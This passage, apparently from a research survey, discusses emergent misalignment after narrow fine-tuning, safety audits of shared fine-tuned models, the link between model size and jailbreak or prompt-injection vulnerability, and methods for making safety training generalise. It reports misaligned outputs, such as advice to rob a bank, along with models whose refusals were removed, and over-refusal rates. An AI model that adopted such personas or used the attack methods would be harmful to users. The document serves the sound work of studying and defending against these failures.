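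A model that has lost its refusals helps with harmful requests, whereas an emergently misaligned model may give harmful advice in reply to an innocent question.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether the bad content caused the misalignment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They prepared sets of correct and incorrect responses to the same kinds of question, covering code and eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set and tested it on 44 prompts about unrelated subjects. Only the incorrect sets produced broad misalignment. For instance, after training on bad advice about cars, the model suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

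Fine-tuning on sets of 6,000 examples produced misalignment even when only a quarter of the health advice was subtly wrong, or only three quarters of the code was insecure.

The OpenAI researchers also repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Training on bad advice made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so the effect does not depend on weakening safety training. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that misalignment and the loss of refusals are separate problems. It fine-tuned eight open models on 13 sets of bad examples. Misaligned behaviour became much more common in some models, but no model's average refusal rate changed by more than about 6 percentage points.

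The main explanation involves personas. A pretrained model has learned to imitate many kinds of character from its training text, including villains and people who give terrible advice as a joke. Imitating such a character makes all the bad fine-tuning examples more probable at once, so fine-tuning strengthens the imitation, including the character's other habits. This would explain why the bad behaviour spreads so far beyond the subject of the fine-tuning data.

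Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found evidence for this with a sparse autoencoder, which Li's team used to choose varied safety examples. One feature of GPT-4o's internal activity, which normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters, was more active in every misaligned model. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. Some reasoning models mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

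Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar results in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They also searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

How common the effect is remains uncertain. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour on prompts outside the training subject, and expressed each increase as a share of the largest increase possible:

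shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B, with no clear relation to model size. Part of Ministral's shift may reflect a loss of ability, since its scores on capability tests also fell by nearly 7 points. Qwen's shift may be small because LoRA could be applied to only some of the components in its unusual architecture. The insecure code that started this line of research produced an average misalignment rate of 0.00 across the eight models on the original eight test questions, although some behaviours became more common on the larger test.

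Emergent misalignment can also be easy to reverse. The OpenAI team fine-tuned a misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on good health advice worked almost as well. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found that misalignment vanished after a few good examples, but traced most of this apparent recovery to a difference in length between the good and bad responses. Once the lengths were evened out, the models could be made misaligned and aligned again repeatedly.

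For 12 of their 13 bad datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts with good responses, and these models' misaligned behaviour hardly increased. They trained the models with LoRA and went through the data only once. The OpenAI team had a less reassuring result when it trained GPT-4o on harmless text written by people. After 5 to 10 steps, the model became slightly incoherent and gave some misaligned responses.

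## Do publicly shared fine-tuned models lose safety before general ability?

Researchers who study benign fine-tuning usually train the models themselves, but many companies download models that others have fine-tuned and shared on sites such as Hugging Face, often without knowing exactly how they were made. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared 20 shared models with the official chat models from the same families. On average, the shared models had lost more general ability than safety, which is evidence against a general rule that safety falls first.

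### How the audit worked

Han and Takahashi started from 2,688 models that people had derived from four small open models. They kept those whose descriptions mentioned fine-tuning or safety, had a language model check how fully each description covered the task, method, data and safety measures, and then chose a varied set by hand. The audit therefore favours well-documented models. It also deliberately includes some unsafe ones, such as models that had been modified to stop refusing requests.

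The main set has 14 models, nine from the Llama 3.2 1B family and five from the Qwen3 1.7B family. Each family includes one official chat model, and the other eight Llama models and four Qwen3 models are compared with their family's official one. Two further sets, one at 8 billion parameters and one at 27 billion, each have an official model and four derived ones.

Every model took the same 15 benchmarks. These have 12,538 prompts, of which about 40% counted towards the results. The researchers used the rest to build a repair for the models. They combined the benchmarks into four scores from 0 to 100, where higher is better:

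- safety, from five sets of harmful prompts, including jailbreaks
- cyber misuse, from five sets of prompts about attacks on computer systems
- over-refusal, from three sets of mostly harmless prompts that look harmful
- general ability, from MMLU and a set of reasoning tasks called BIG-bench Hard.

The table shows the average number of points that the derived models had lost. A negative number is an improvement.

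| Family | Safety | Cyber misuse | Over-refusal | General ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B (8 models) | 4.9 | 4.8 | −2.6 | 9.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B (4) | −0.7 | 2.3 | 20.1 | 9.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (4) | −1.4 | 8.4 | 3.8 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3.5 27B (4) | 2.3 | −0.1 | 3.5 | 8.5 |

General ability fell further than safety in all four families. This was also true in log-odds, so the result doesn't depend on using percentage points. In the small Qwen models, safety did not fall on average, and the main change for the worse was a large rise in over-refusal.

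### The spread between models

The averages hide very large differences. These are the points lost by each of the 12 small models:

| Model | Purpose | Safety | Cyber misuse | Over-refusal | General ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Pretrained only | 17.5 | 34.5 | −3.5 | 13.5 |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | Conversation, content safety | 14.2 | 29.9 | 0.8 | 12.5 |
| APIGen-FC | Calling software tools | 1.1 | 4.9 | 0.9 | 8.7 |
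| Instruct-v2-FC | Calling software tools | 5.7 | −4.3 | 1.7 | 12.0 |
| Abliterated | Removing refusals | 1.9 | −0.7 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| code-instruct | Coding | 3.1 | 2.1 | −12.6 | 12.4 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | Following instructions | −6.2 | −11.6 | 0.5 | 5.4 |
| CyberXP Agent | Assessing cyber threats | 2.0 | −16.2 | −10.3 | 9.9 |
| Sushi-Coder (Qwen) | Coding | 13.5 | 15.8 | 9.0 | 16.9 |
| DynaGuard (Qwen) | Checking text against rules | −0.5 | 4.3 | 23.0 | 13.6 |
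| hh_harmful (Qwen) | Training on harmful data | 2.7 | −2.9 | 18.6 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | Calling software tools | −18.5 | −8.2 | 29.7 | 0.6 |

The first model in the table never had instruction tuning, so its low safety score isn't a loss caused by further fine-tuning. Excluding that model, the Llama models lose an average of 3.1 points of safety and 9.0 points of general ability.

Two other Llama models, Aegis and code-instruct, probably also started from the pretrained model. In the layer that Han and Takahashi measured, both models' parameters differ from the official chat model's by 18.3%, the same as the pretrained model's do. The other five models differ by at most 3.8%. If Aegis and code-instruct never had the chat model's safety training, fine-tuning can't have removed it. Leaving out all three reduces the average loss to 0.9 points of safety and 7.6 of general ability.

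The Qwen average depends heavily on Qwen3-1.7B-FC. This model gained 18.5 points on safety but lost 29.7 on over-refusal, so it probably just refuses more prompts of every kind. The other three Qwen models lost 5.2 points of safety on average, still much less than they lost in general ability.

All 20 models, from four families, lost some general ability, while seven became safer. Safety fell further than general ability in five models, but the difference was more than four points in only one, a 27-billion-parameter model whose makers had removed its refusals.

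Nine of the 20 models were tuned for coding, tool use, following instructions or assessing cyber threats. On average, these nine lost 2.0 points of safety and 11.1 points of general ability, so the deliberately unsafe models and those built for safety work do not explain the overall result.

### Larger models

Among the 8-billion-parameter models, changes in safety ranged from a loss of 13.3 points for LeetCoder, a coding model, to a gain of 11.9 for Nvidia's Nemotron Safety Guard. A model trained on a dataset labelled as harmful lost 31.2 points of general ability but became slightly safer. This model refuses harmful requests in the excerpts that Han and Takahashi print, so its training data may well have contained refusals.

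At 27 billion parameters, the largest loss of general ability was 20.9 points, in a coding model. Its makers had pruned it (removed parts of it) before retraining, which may explain much of the loss. The model answered one harmful request with a string of punctuation marks, which the judges labelled a successful attack.

Even without the model that lost the most general ability in each of these two families, general ability still fell further than safety. The 8-billion-parameter models lost 7.4 points of general ability and gained 0.8 points of safety, while the 27-billion-parameter models lost 4.3 points of general ability and 1.7 points of safety.

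### How far to trust the scores

The general ability scores of the smallest models are suspiciously low. The official Llama 1B chat model scored 16.9, and the models derived from it averaged 7.3. MMLU makes up half of this score and has four options per question, so guessing should give at least 12.5. The derived models must often have failed to give a usable answer. One of them said it could not answer a simple division problem because the question involved mathematics. Some of the measured loss is therefore probably a failure to follow the test format rather than lost knowledge. The larger models scored well above the guessing level, so they are better evidence.

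The safety labels are a bigger problem. Three language models judged each response, and the majority vote set the label. On responses from the repaired models, all three agreed only 22.4% of the time. Most of the labels have just two options, so three judges choosing at random would agree 25% of the time.

Han and Takahashi also had another AI model check samples of the majority labels. It agreed with 95% of them on MMLU and 79% on HarmBench, one of the safety benchmarks, but only 53% on one of the cyber misuse benchmarks. Labeling errors tend to shrink measured changes. If the labels were right 79% of the time for both safe and unsafe responses, the Llama models' true safety loss would be about 8.4 points, rather than the measured 4.9. The same correction at 95% accuracy raises the loss of general ability from 9.5 to 10.5 points. The loss of general ability would still be larger than the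 loss of safety, but by about 2 points instead of 4.6.

All the models also received a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's message, telling them to refuse unsafe requests. Lyu and colleagues found that adding a safety prompt at the time of use can restore much of the safety lost in fine-tuning, so these models may be less safe without one than they were in the audit.

The results for uncensored models add to this doubt. The small Llama model with its refusals removed lost only 1.9 points of safety, and an "uncensored" 8-billion-parameter model scored 3.8 points higher on safety than the official model. By contrast, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) found that 20 shared models modified to reduce their safety complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. The models and prompts were different, and some attempts to remove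 refusals may fail. But if a safety score hardly changes when refusals are deliberately removed, it could also miss accidental losses of safety.

### Other audits of shared models

An older audit, *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024), also found mixed results. It tested 12 popular models that people had derived from six small chat models by Google, Meta and Microsoft. Each model received 2,400 prompts, and a classifier counted the hateful responses. The rate fell in four models and rose in eight, but it rose by more than two percentage points in only three, one of which was deliberately uncensored.

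Hawkins and colleagues also fine-tuned the same six chat models on Dolly, a general instruction dataset. This raised the toxicity rate by 2.5 to 7.7 points in five of the six. The average rise was 3.6 points, compared with 1.6 for the shared models, which were tested with the same prompts and classifier. The study didn't measure general ability, and toxicity is only one part of safety. None of the 12 shared models came with published safety results, so users couldn't easily tell which ones had become worse.

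Models for particular professions can be very unsafe. Hui, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested nine legal, financial and medical models in *TRIDENT: Benchmarking LLM Safety in Finance, Medicine, and Law*, which is unrelated to Wu and colleagues' safety dataset of the same name. The benchmark has 2,635 harmful prompts that ask for help with breaches of professional ethics. Several of the legal and financial models were among the least safe of the 19 models in the study. One legal model, asked how to leak a client's information to the press, suggested ways to avoid being identified. But the researchers did not compare these models with the ones they were built from, so the results don't show whether specialised training made them less safe.

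The clearest exception to Han and Takahashi's pattern comes from training for reasoning. DeepSeek fine-tuned several models from other companies on the output of its reasoning model R1 and released them. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that one of the fine-tuned models was less safe than its original in every safety test. Since this training is meant to improve reasoning, safety probably fell while ability rose. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) found that additional safety training made such models safer than their originals, with no notable loss of reasoning.

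### Why controlled experiments give a different answer

Controlled experiments such as those by Qi and colleagues measure how one kind of fine-tuning changes a particular chat model, while an audit compares shared models made with different data and methods, and sometimes from different starting models. Some makers trained their models to refuse more and others to refuse less, so these changes partly cancel out in an average. Both results can be right, because fine-tuning on harmless data can badly damage a model's safety even if the average shared model has not lost much.

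The studies also used different prompts. Qi and colleagues used direct harmful requests. The original models refused nearly all of them, so almost any weakening would show. Han and Takahashi's safety score also covers jailbreaks and attempts to slip instructions into other text, and the official small models scored only 55.8 (Llama) and 64.0 (Qwen). A serious loss on direct requests can look modest when averaged with tests that the original model was already failing. The audit has little bearing on the experiments with rewritten prompts, because those changed the requests and kept the model fixed.

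Developers also choose which version of a model to share. Vishnubhotla and colleagues saved their models after each of five passes through the training data. Safety generally got worse in the first two passes and then improved, and by the end both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before fine-tuning. Accuracy on the task was also usually highest at the end, so a developer would most likely use the final version. Qi and colleagues tested their models after a single pass. But this can't be the whole explanation, because one model that Fraser and colleagues trained was still very unsafe after four passes.

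An audit of finished models also cannot show whether safety or quality declined first during training. In the training runs by Guo and colleagues, most of the safety loss came before most of the quality loss. A shared model that has lost a lot of both could have lost them in the same order.

### A repair taken from the original model

Han and Takahashi also tried to repair the shared models without retraining them. For each family, they calculated a direction for each layer of the official chat model from harmful and harmless prompts, much as other researchers find a refusal direction. They then made a small change to the parameters of every derived model in that family. If y is the output of one of the altered components and v is the direction for that layer, scaled to length one, the new output is

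y + λ(v · y)v.

The part of the output along v grows by a factor of 1 + λ, and the rest stays the same. The researchers set λ to 0.2 for the small models and 0.4 for the larger ones. The table shows how many points the derived models gained on average. A negative number for over-refusal means the models refused more harmless requests.

| Family | Safety | Cyber misuse | Over-refusal | General ability |
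| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.5 | 2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 3.5 | 9.0 | −1.9 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.3 | 3.9 | −4.4 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 5.6 | 3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 |

The small Llama models ended up safer on average than the official chat model but recovered none of their lost general ability. Three of the eight got worse overall. A more aggressive version of the repair raised the small Qwen models' cyber misuse score by 26.8 points but made them refuse about 95% of the harmless prompts.

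The repair's results depend heavily on which harmless prompts are used to calculate v. The researchers first used prompts from the over-refusal and general ability benchmarks, so v pointed away from the model's normal handling of those prompts. When they used ordinary Alpaca instructions instead, the repair's effect on over-refusal in Vikhr-Instruct changed from a loss of 4.8 points to a gain of 1.2.

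The safety gains are uncertain because they depend on which judge labels the responses. The small Llama models gained 12.1 points under the largest judge's labels, but essentially nothing under those of either other judge. The prompts used to build the repair also came from the same benchmarks as the test prompts, so the gains may be smaller on unfamiliar kinds of request.

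## Are smaller models less safe on unfamiliar prompts?

Most of the shared models that Han and Takahashi audited had only one to two billion parameters, a size people choose because it runs on cheap hardware. In most safety tests, the smallest models fail more often. Above roughly 4 billion parameters, the evidence is mixed, and how a developer trained a model seems to matter more than its size.

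### The same requests for twelve models

*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (Pal, 2026) tested 12 models on 400 plain harmful requests, then on the same requests wrapped in published text that people had written to get round refusals. An automated judge labelled a response unsafe if it complied with the request.

| Model | Parameters | Unsafe, plain | Unsafe, wrapped | Shift in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
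| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.5 billion | 11.8% | 70.8% | 2.90 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7 billion | 8.8% | 51.2% | 2.39 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 72 billion | 1.8% | 12.6% | 2.06 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 billion | 16.0% | 65.6% | 2.30 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 billion | 10.6% | 53.8% | 2.28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 3.4% | 17.4% | 1.79 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 billion | 16.8% | 65.2% | 2.23 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8 billion | 4.8% | 25.4% | 1.91 |
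| Mixtral 8x7B | 47 billion | 6.0% | 41.0% | 2.39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 1.8% | 12.0% | 2.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | not public | 2.0% | 13.4% | 2.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not public | 1.8% | 9.4% | 1.73 |

In both the Qwen and Llama families, the unsafe response rate falls steeply as model size increases. Wrapping made every model less safe, by 1.7 to 2.9 log-odds units. A shift of 2 units multiplies the odds of an unsafe response by e², or about 7.4, which raises a rate of 2% to about 13% (an increase of 11 percentage points) and a rate of 20% to about 65% (an increase of 45).

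This explains most of the difference between small and large models. The average shift was 2.3 for the six models with up to 7 billion parameters and 2.0 for the other six, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Small models seem to carry their safety over to wrapped requests nearly as well as large ones, but they start out less safe, so a similar shift produces many more unsafe responses. Pal did not measure general quality, so we can't tell from this study whether the safety–quality gap is wider in small models.

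Some models may also have been trained on more text like the wrapping than others were. Developers can train on published text of this kind, as the WildJailbreak data set shows. The larger models in the study were also generally newer or had better safety training.

### How the judge and the set-up limit the result

One person checked about 80 of each model's responses. Pal measured how well this person and the judge agreed using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.91 for Qwen2.5 72B but only 0.71 for Qwen2.5 0.5B, and across the 12 models it was lower for those with more unsafe responses (a correlation of −0.96). The judge is therefore least reliable for the models that appear least safe, and kappa doesn't show whether it overcounts or undercounts their unsafe responses. The high kappa values for large models are also uncertain, since a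 sample of 80 responses from Qwen2.5 72B would contain only about six unsafe ones.

As a stress test, Pal assumed that the judge had wrongly counted every incoherent response as unsafe, and subtracted them all. Without Phi-3.5-mini, the small models' average for wrapped requests fell from 61% to 40%, and the large models' average fell from 18% to 16%. This narrowed the gap from 43 percentage points to 24, which is still large.

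The evidence that small models shift slightly more is much weaker. If the judge caught 90% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 1% of safe ones, correcting for its mistakes would shrink the difference between the two groups from 0.33 to 0.03. If it wrongly flagged 1.8%, all the unsafe responses counted for the safest models before correction could be mistakes.

The models also differed in more than size. Pal ran the small models locally, with their parameters rounded to 4 bits to save memory, and used the large ones through online services, which may add their own filters. The randomness settings also varied between models, and the Llama family combines two releases. Running the same model both locally and online would have shown how much the set-up matters, but Pal did not do this.

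### Two models that don't fit

Phi-3.5-mini is only slightly larger than Llama 3.2 3B but had less than half its unsafe response rate on wrapped requests. Pal describes this difference as the least stable result in the study, but Phi's rate was still lower after the stress test, at 16.2% compared with Llama's 36.4%. Phi was the only local model that always chose its most probable next token, which may have lowered its unsafe response rate.

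Pal also measured the distance between internal activity for refusals and for compliant responses within each of two models, Phi and Qwen2.5 0.5B, in units of the spread within each group of responses. For Phi, the distance fell from 6.8 on plain requests to 4.0 on wrapped ones, so the two groups stayed well apart. For Qwen, it fell from 1.6 to 0.4, so the groups largely overlapped. This fits the idea that wrapping blurs the refusal signal more in some models than in others. But Phi has over seven times as many parameters as this Qwen model, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of training.

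Mixtral breaks the pattern in the other direction. It has 47 billion parameters but was much less safe than the 70-billion models. As a mixture-of-experts model, it uses only about 13 billion of its parameters for each token, and its rate of 41% roughly fits the trend for a model of that size. The design is probably not the cause, because DeepSeek-V3 also uses it and was among the safest. Mixtral was the oldest model in the study, and *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) attributes its low refusal rate on another set of prompts to a lack of explicit safety tuning.

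### Below four billion parameters

Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, found an even sharper divide between small models. They tested 10 models on 94 prompts that tried to override the models' rules, and six of the models on another 73 prompts, many long and complex. Some models timed out on the second set, so the table shows how many of the completed responses were unsafe.

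| Model | Unsafe, first set (of 94) | Unsafe, second set (of those completed) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 67 (71%) | 8 of 55 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0 | none completed |
| Gemma 3 1B | 59 (63%) | 49 of 53 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | – |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 29 (31%) | 7 of 42 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 36 of 52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 32 (34%) | 1 of 55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0 | – |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 0 | – |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | – |

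On the first set, every model with at least 3 billion parameters recorded no failures, and every smaller one failed on at least 31% of the prompts. Such a clean split is suspicious, especially since Phi-3 and Mistral often returned nothing, which counted as safe. The researchers suspect a built-in safety block, but a technical fault could produce the same empty responses. Qwen3 4B's result is also harder to trust because the model didn't complete a single response on the second set.

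The second set reversed the order for Llama. The 3-billion-parameter model gave unsafe responses to 36 prompts and the 1-billion-parameter model to 7, and timeouts explain little of that difference. The smaller model may look safer only because it couldn't follow complicated prompts, a problem Huang and colleagues also saw. Qwen3 1.7B, the worst model on the first set, did fairly well on the second. Jaiswal and colleagues conclude that size alone does not explain safety, and the second set supports that conclusion better than the first does.

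Other evidence suggests a change at around 4 billion parameters. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) scored 121 models in nine areas, including safety, privacy, factual accuracy and secure coding. In the Qwen3.5 family, the overall score rose from 59.0 at 0.8 billion parameters to 73.4 at 4 billion, but reached only 76.3 at 27 billion. Scores flattened similarly in Gemma and Llama models. Since the overall score covers much more than safety, the smallest models' low scores could reflect a general lack of ability.

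### What one copy of a model can show

Nearly all these comparisons use one copy of each model, so they can't show whether a copy retrained from scratch would fail on the same prompts. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1-billion-parameter models in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. For each of 25 data mixtures, they took three models pretrained on the same data from different random seeds. They then gave each model the same safety training in two separate runs, with the examples in a different order, which produced 150 chat models.

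The researchers collected 20 responses from every model to each of 3,212 wrapped harmful requests and calculated how often the model failed to refuse each request. They then compared these rates between models, correcting for randomness in the responses.

| What differed between two models | Average correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Order of examples in later training | 0.984 |
| Pretraining run, with the same data | 0.811 |
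| Pretraining run and data | 0.779 |

Repeating pretraining on the same data changed the set of prompts a model failed on almost as much as pretraining on different data did. Even when the seed was also the same, the correlation between runs was only 0.84, because tiny differences in hardware calculations can build up during training.

The overall failure rate depended more on the data. The data mixture accounted for about 49% of the variation between models, the pretraining run for 32% and the order of later training examples for 19%, though all three estimates are rough.

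The judge in this study often missed refusals. Its labels gave an average non-refusal rate of 52.8%, compared with 27.8% after a correction based on human labels. The absolute rates are therefore doubtful, but the main pattern also appeared when the researchers labelled 1,200 responses themselves.

These results matter for any comparison of sizes because a small and a large model normally come from different pretraining runs, so they could fail on different prompts even if size had no effect. A request that the small model answers and the large one refuses is therefore weak evidence about the effect of size.

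Average rates are more reliable to compare, but they vary too. A single model's rate typically lay 3.44 percentage points from the average for its data mixture. When Chang and colleagues compared two mixtures using one model of each, they got the wrong order 23.4% of the time. If the rates for two model sizes each had this error, the difference between them would have a standard error of 3.44 × √2, or about 4.9 points, so a gap of less than about 10 points could be due to chance variation in training. The 58-point gap between the smallest and largest Qwen models in Pal's study is far larger than that, but the 8-point gap between Phi-3.5-mini and Llama 3.1 70B could be due to chance. The error for large models is unknown, since hardly anyone can afford to pretrain one several times.

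### Larger models and later training

Among larger models, there may be no general size trend. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 open models from 13 families, with 3 to 235 billion parameters, on five sets of safety prompts. Gemma models became safer with size, but GPT-OSS, Qwen, Llama and the models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on its reasoning model's output became less safe. Most families contributed only a few sizes. The paper also ranked models by their worst result under several kinds of added pressure to comply, so the ranking describes resistance to a determined attacker better than behaviour on ordinary unfamiliar prompts.

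The three safest models, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and GPT-OSS-120B, all reason in writing before they answer. Reasoning helped most under the strongest pressure. GPT-OSS-120B gave no unsafe responses to AdvBench requests in its slower reasoning mode, compared with 35.2% in its faster mode. Without added pressure, the effect was often the reverse. These are the unsafe response rates on SORRY-Bench for four models that can work in either mode:

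| Model | Fast mode | Reasoning mode, final answer only | Reasoning mode, answer or written reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.8% | 11.5% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.0% | 13.3% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 6.5% | 9.3% | 15.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 14.9% | 9.1% | 12.3% |

Li and colleagues count a response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the answer is harmful, which makes reasoning mode look less safe than it would to a user who sees only the answer. The size comparison in the table also depends on the mode. Qwen3 32B was slightly safer than Qwen3 8B in fast mode but slightly less safe in reasoning mode, whether one counts harmful reasoning or only harmful answers.

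Training after pretraining could greatly change a model's safety without changing its size. Qwen3-Next has an instruction-following version and a reasoning version, both built from the same pretrained model, and their safety differed markedly. In general, the separately trained reasoning versions were easier to prompt into unsafe responses.

After DeepSeek fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on R1's output, a process called distillation, the model's unsafe response rate on AdvBench under one kind of pressure rose from 7.9% to 58.6%. Li and colleagues describe a general loss of safety from distillation, but after distillation Qwen3 8B and Qwen2.5 32B were more resistant to this kind of pressure. Some of the models DeepSeek started from had only been pretrained, so they had little safety training to lose.

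### Size against training recipe

Models of the same size can differ widely in safety. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) audited 21 open models for both unsafe responses and over-refusal. On one benchmark, Qwen2.5 7B answered 0.16% of harmful prompts unsafely, while DeepSeek-R1-7B answered 29.7% unsafely. Airavata, also a 7-billion-parameter model, did poorly on both measures, with 11.7% unsafe responses and 40.7% over-refusal. Refusal behavior seemed more consistent within model families than between them, but with so few versions per family, the difference was not statistically significant.

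The scores from Deniz and colleagues support the same conclusion. For resistance to jailbreaks, five Qwen3.5 models from 4 to 122 billion parameters all scored between 98.6 and 99.5 out of 100, while Llama 3.3 70B scored 47.8. The small Qwen model's resistance came with over-refusal. It answered 37% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench, which resemble harmful requests, while Llama answered 95%. Llama also scored higher on the general safety tests, with 94.1 against 85.2. The two developers seem to have made different trade-offs, and Qwen's hardly changed with model size.

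A large model can also be much less safe than Pal's results suggest. On four tougher attack tests in *HARC*, Llama 3.1 70B had an average harmfulness score of 0.618 on a scale from 0 to 1, so its size alone had not made it safe. Further safety training cut the score to 0.064 and left general ability unchanged, although over-refusal rose by a few points.

These results suggest that above about 4 billion parameters, the training recipe predicts safety better than size does. Below that, small size seems to make models less safe, though good training may reduce the effect. The main evidence against this cutoff is the fall from 51% to 13% between Pal's 7- and 72-billion-parameter Qwen models, but that fall coincides with a switch from local models with rounded weights to online services. Pal also notes that HarmBench found no link between size and robustness within model families from 7 to 70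 billion parameters.

Smaller versions of commercial models may still be riskier in agent tasks. *AM-Bench* (2026) reports misaligned actions in 12.5% of its tests for GPT-5.4, 14.3% for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini and 18.5% for the smallest version, nano. In simpler scenarios that offered only an opportunity to misbehave, the rates were 8.9%, 18.1% and 20.2%. OpenAI has not said how many parameters these models have or whether their safety training was the same, so size may not explain the differences.

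A larger model may also learn more from the same safety examples. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) studied models that classify text and found that, without explicit safety training, larger ones were not consistently more robust. When trained on attacks, the larger models needed fewer examples but more computing power to improve.

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed data from that work and found that the computing needed to bring attack success below 10% grew roughly as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters. A model ten times larger would need about four times as much computing for its defence (between 2.6 and 6 times, given the uncertainty in the exponent), which is less in proportion to its size. If chat models behave similarly, a developer who gives every size the same safety examples will tend to leave the smallest model the least protected.

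## Which training methods make safe behaviour carry over to new prompts?

Developers can fix a safety failure by training the model to refuse harmful prompts of the form that caused it, but they cannot list every form in advance. A training method that makes safety learned on some prompts carry over to others would be better. A fair test of such a method measures safety on prompts unlike the safety training data, general quality, and over-refusal. Few studies measure all three, and several prominent comparisons of training methods did not measure safety at all.

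### Imitation and reinforcement learning

Instruction tuning is a form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns by imitating example responses. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model learns from scores on its own responses. Kirk and colleagues compared the two in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). Models trained with RL did better on new inputs, especially those least like the training data, but their responses were less varied. The tests covered summarising and following instructions, not safety. Chu and colleagues later reached a similar conclusion, which became the slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes".

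Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, traced much of the problem to the training prompts. One of their tasks was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Every training prompt called the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". On test prompts that renamed the moves, for example to the numbers 1 to 4, the model's success rate rose briefly during training and then fell to almost zero.

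The researchers then kept the new names in the prompt but scored the answers by the old ones. The models scored nearly as well as they had on the original puzzles. They could still solve the puzzles but ignored the instructions, which had never changed during training.

To fix this, Lin and colleagues gave the moves random names in each training example and explained the names in the prompt. Models trained this way did much better with unfamiliar names and about as well as before with familiar ones. Adding worked reasoning to the examples helped with harder puzzles, and the two changes together matched or beat reinforcement learning.

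Safety data can easily have the same flaw, for example if every harmful request is a direct instruction in English.

The amount of training data also affects how well training carries over to new tasks. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5 7B on mathematics problems and tested it on 12 other kinds of reasoning task. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8, and imitating one correct solution per problem did less well. But reinforcement learning had used eight solutions per problem, and imitation did about as well when it used the same total, about 138,000 solutions. Around 98,000 of these had wrong final answers, and including them still helped. Imitation did better than reinforcement learning when 90% of the solutions came from the model trained by reinforcement learning and 10% came from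 a larger model.

Hou and colleagues think the extra solutions help because they include rare methods. They support this with a mathematical analysis of a simplified transformer, the type of network behind these models. In it, imitation and reinforcement learning both do well on familiar problems, but imitation does worse on unfamiliar ones when its examples cover too few solution methods. With enough methods covered, imitation can match reinforcement learning.

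Some of the original gap may have little to do with reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with up to ten options per question, the model that had imitated the larger model's solutions scored 1.1%. Random guessing should score about 10%, so the model must usually have failed to give a usable answer.

These results don't show that reinforcement learning is unnecessary, because the best data in Hou's experiments came mostly from a model trained with it, and so did the worked reasoning that Lin and colleagues used. Both studies give good reason to think that narrow data causes some failures of imitation, but they measured only task skill and didn't test whether reinforcement learning makes refusals carry over better than imitation does.

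### Teaching reasons instead of refusals

Training a model on the reasons for a refusal, not just the refusal itself, might help it recognise other requests it should refuse. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI applied this idea in *Deliberative Alignment* (2024) by teaching reasoning models the text of safety rules and training them to reason about those rules before answering. They report better resistance to jailbreaks, fewer refusals of harmless requests and better generalisation to unfamiliar prompts.

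OpenAI used the method on its o-series models, but the o1 models still answered some harmful requests that had been reworded in the past tense.

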